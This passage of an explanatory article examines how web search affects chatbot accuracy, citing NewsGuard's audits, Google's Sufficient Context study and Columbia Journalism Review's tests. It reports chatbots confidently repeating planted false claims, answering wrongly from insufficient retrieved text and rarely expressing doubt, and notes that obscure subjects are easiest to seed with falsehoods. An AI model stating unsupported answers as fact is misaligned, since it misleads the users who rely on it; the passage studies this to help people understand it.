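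He chose a subject nobody else had written about, so his page had no competition. Bixonimania had none either, because no real doctor had reason to write about a disease that did not exist. A false claim about diabetes would have had to outrank thousands of accurate pages. Search is therefore easiest to manipulate on obscure subjects, which are also those a model has learned least about in training.

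False claims about current events also have an advantage, because they can appear online before anyone publishes a correction. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in circulation.

| Chatbots' replies | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |
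| Did not give an answer | 31% | 0% |

NewsGuard attributes the change largely to web search. In 2024 the chatbots often replied that they had no information from after their cutoff. A year later they always answered, which produced more corrections but also almost twice as many false claims. Slightly more than half of the replies that replaced refusals repeated the falsehood.

A third of NewsGuard's questions imitate someone who wants to spread the claim, so the 35% does not reflect ordinary use. NewsGuard also sells data on unreliable sites to AI developers, so it has a financial interest in the problem. But the choice of questions probably doesn't explain why refusals disappeared, because NewsGuard used the same method in both years.

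### When the search finds nothing useful

If no web page gives the Westerbrook library's opening year, a search will still return something, perhaps the library's opening hours and an article about the town hall, built in 1908. Neither answers the question, but the prompt now contains a year next to the town's name, which may make the model more confident that the library opened in 1908 than it would have been without the search.

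Hailey Joren and colleagues at Google measured this effect in the 2024 paper *Sufficient Context*. They separated cases in which the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question from those in which it did not. Without any retrieved text, Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer many of the others. Insufficient text made it decline less often, and its share of wrong answers rose to 66.1%.

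Larger models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered well when the text was sufficient, but too often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it was not. Joren and colleagues then used the model's confidence and a separate judgement of whether the text was sufficient to decide when to withhold an answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%.

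Columbia Journalism Review's test with news excerpts showed the same weakness in products people used. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its replies and never declined to answer. Bing did better in Simon Willison's 2023 experiment, replying that the invented article about Taylor Swift was not available.

An obscure subject is harder for a model than an invented one. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real works by little-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined far more often when the work was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure work leaves some traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but too few to make it accurate. This resembles Claude's invented answer about Andrej Karpathy, whose name was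 familiar although the requested fact was not.

Search can create the same situation in the prompt when it finds pages about the right person or place that lack the fact the user wants. A useful reply would distinguish what the pages contain from what they lack. In the Westerbrook case, the reply could link to the library's page and note that none of the search results gave an opening year. The user would then know that it might be worth calling the town archive.
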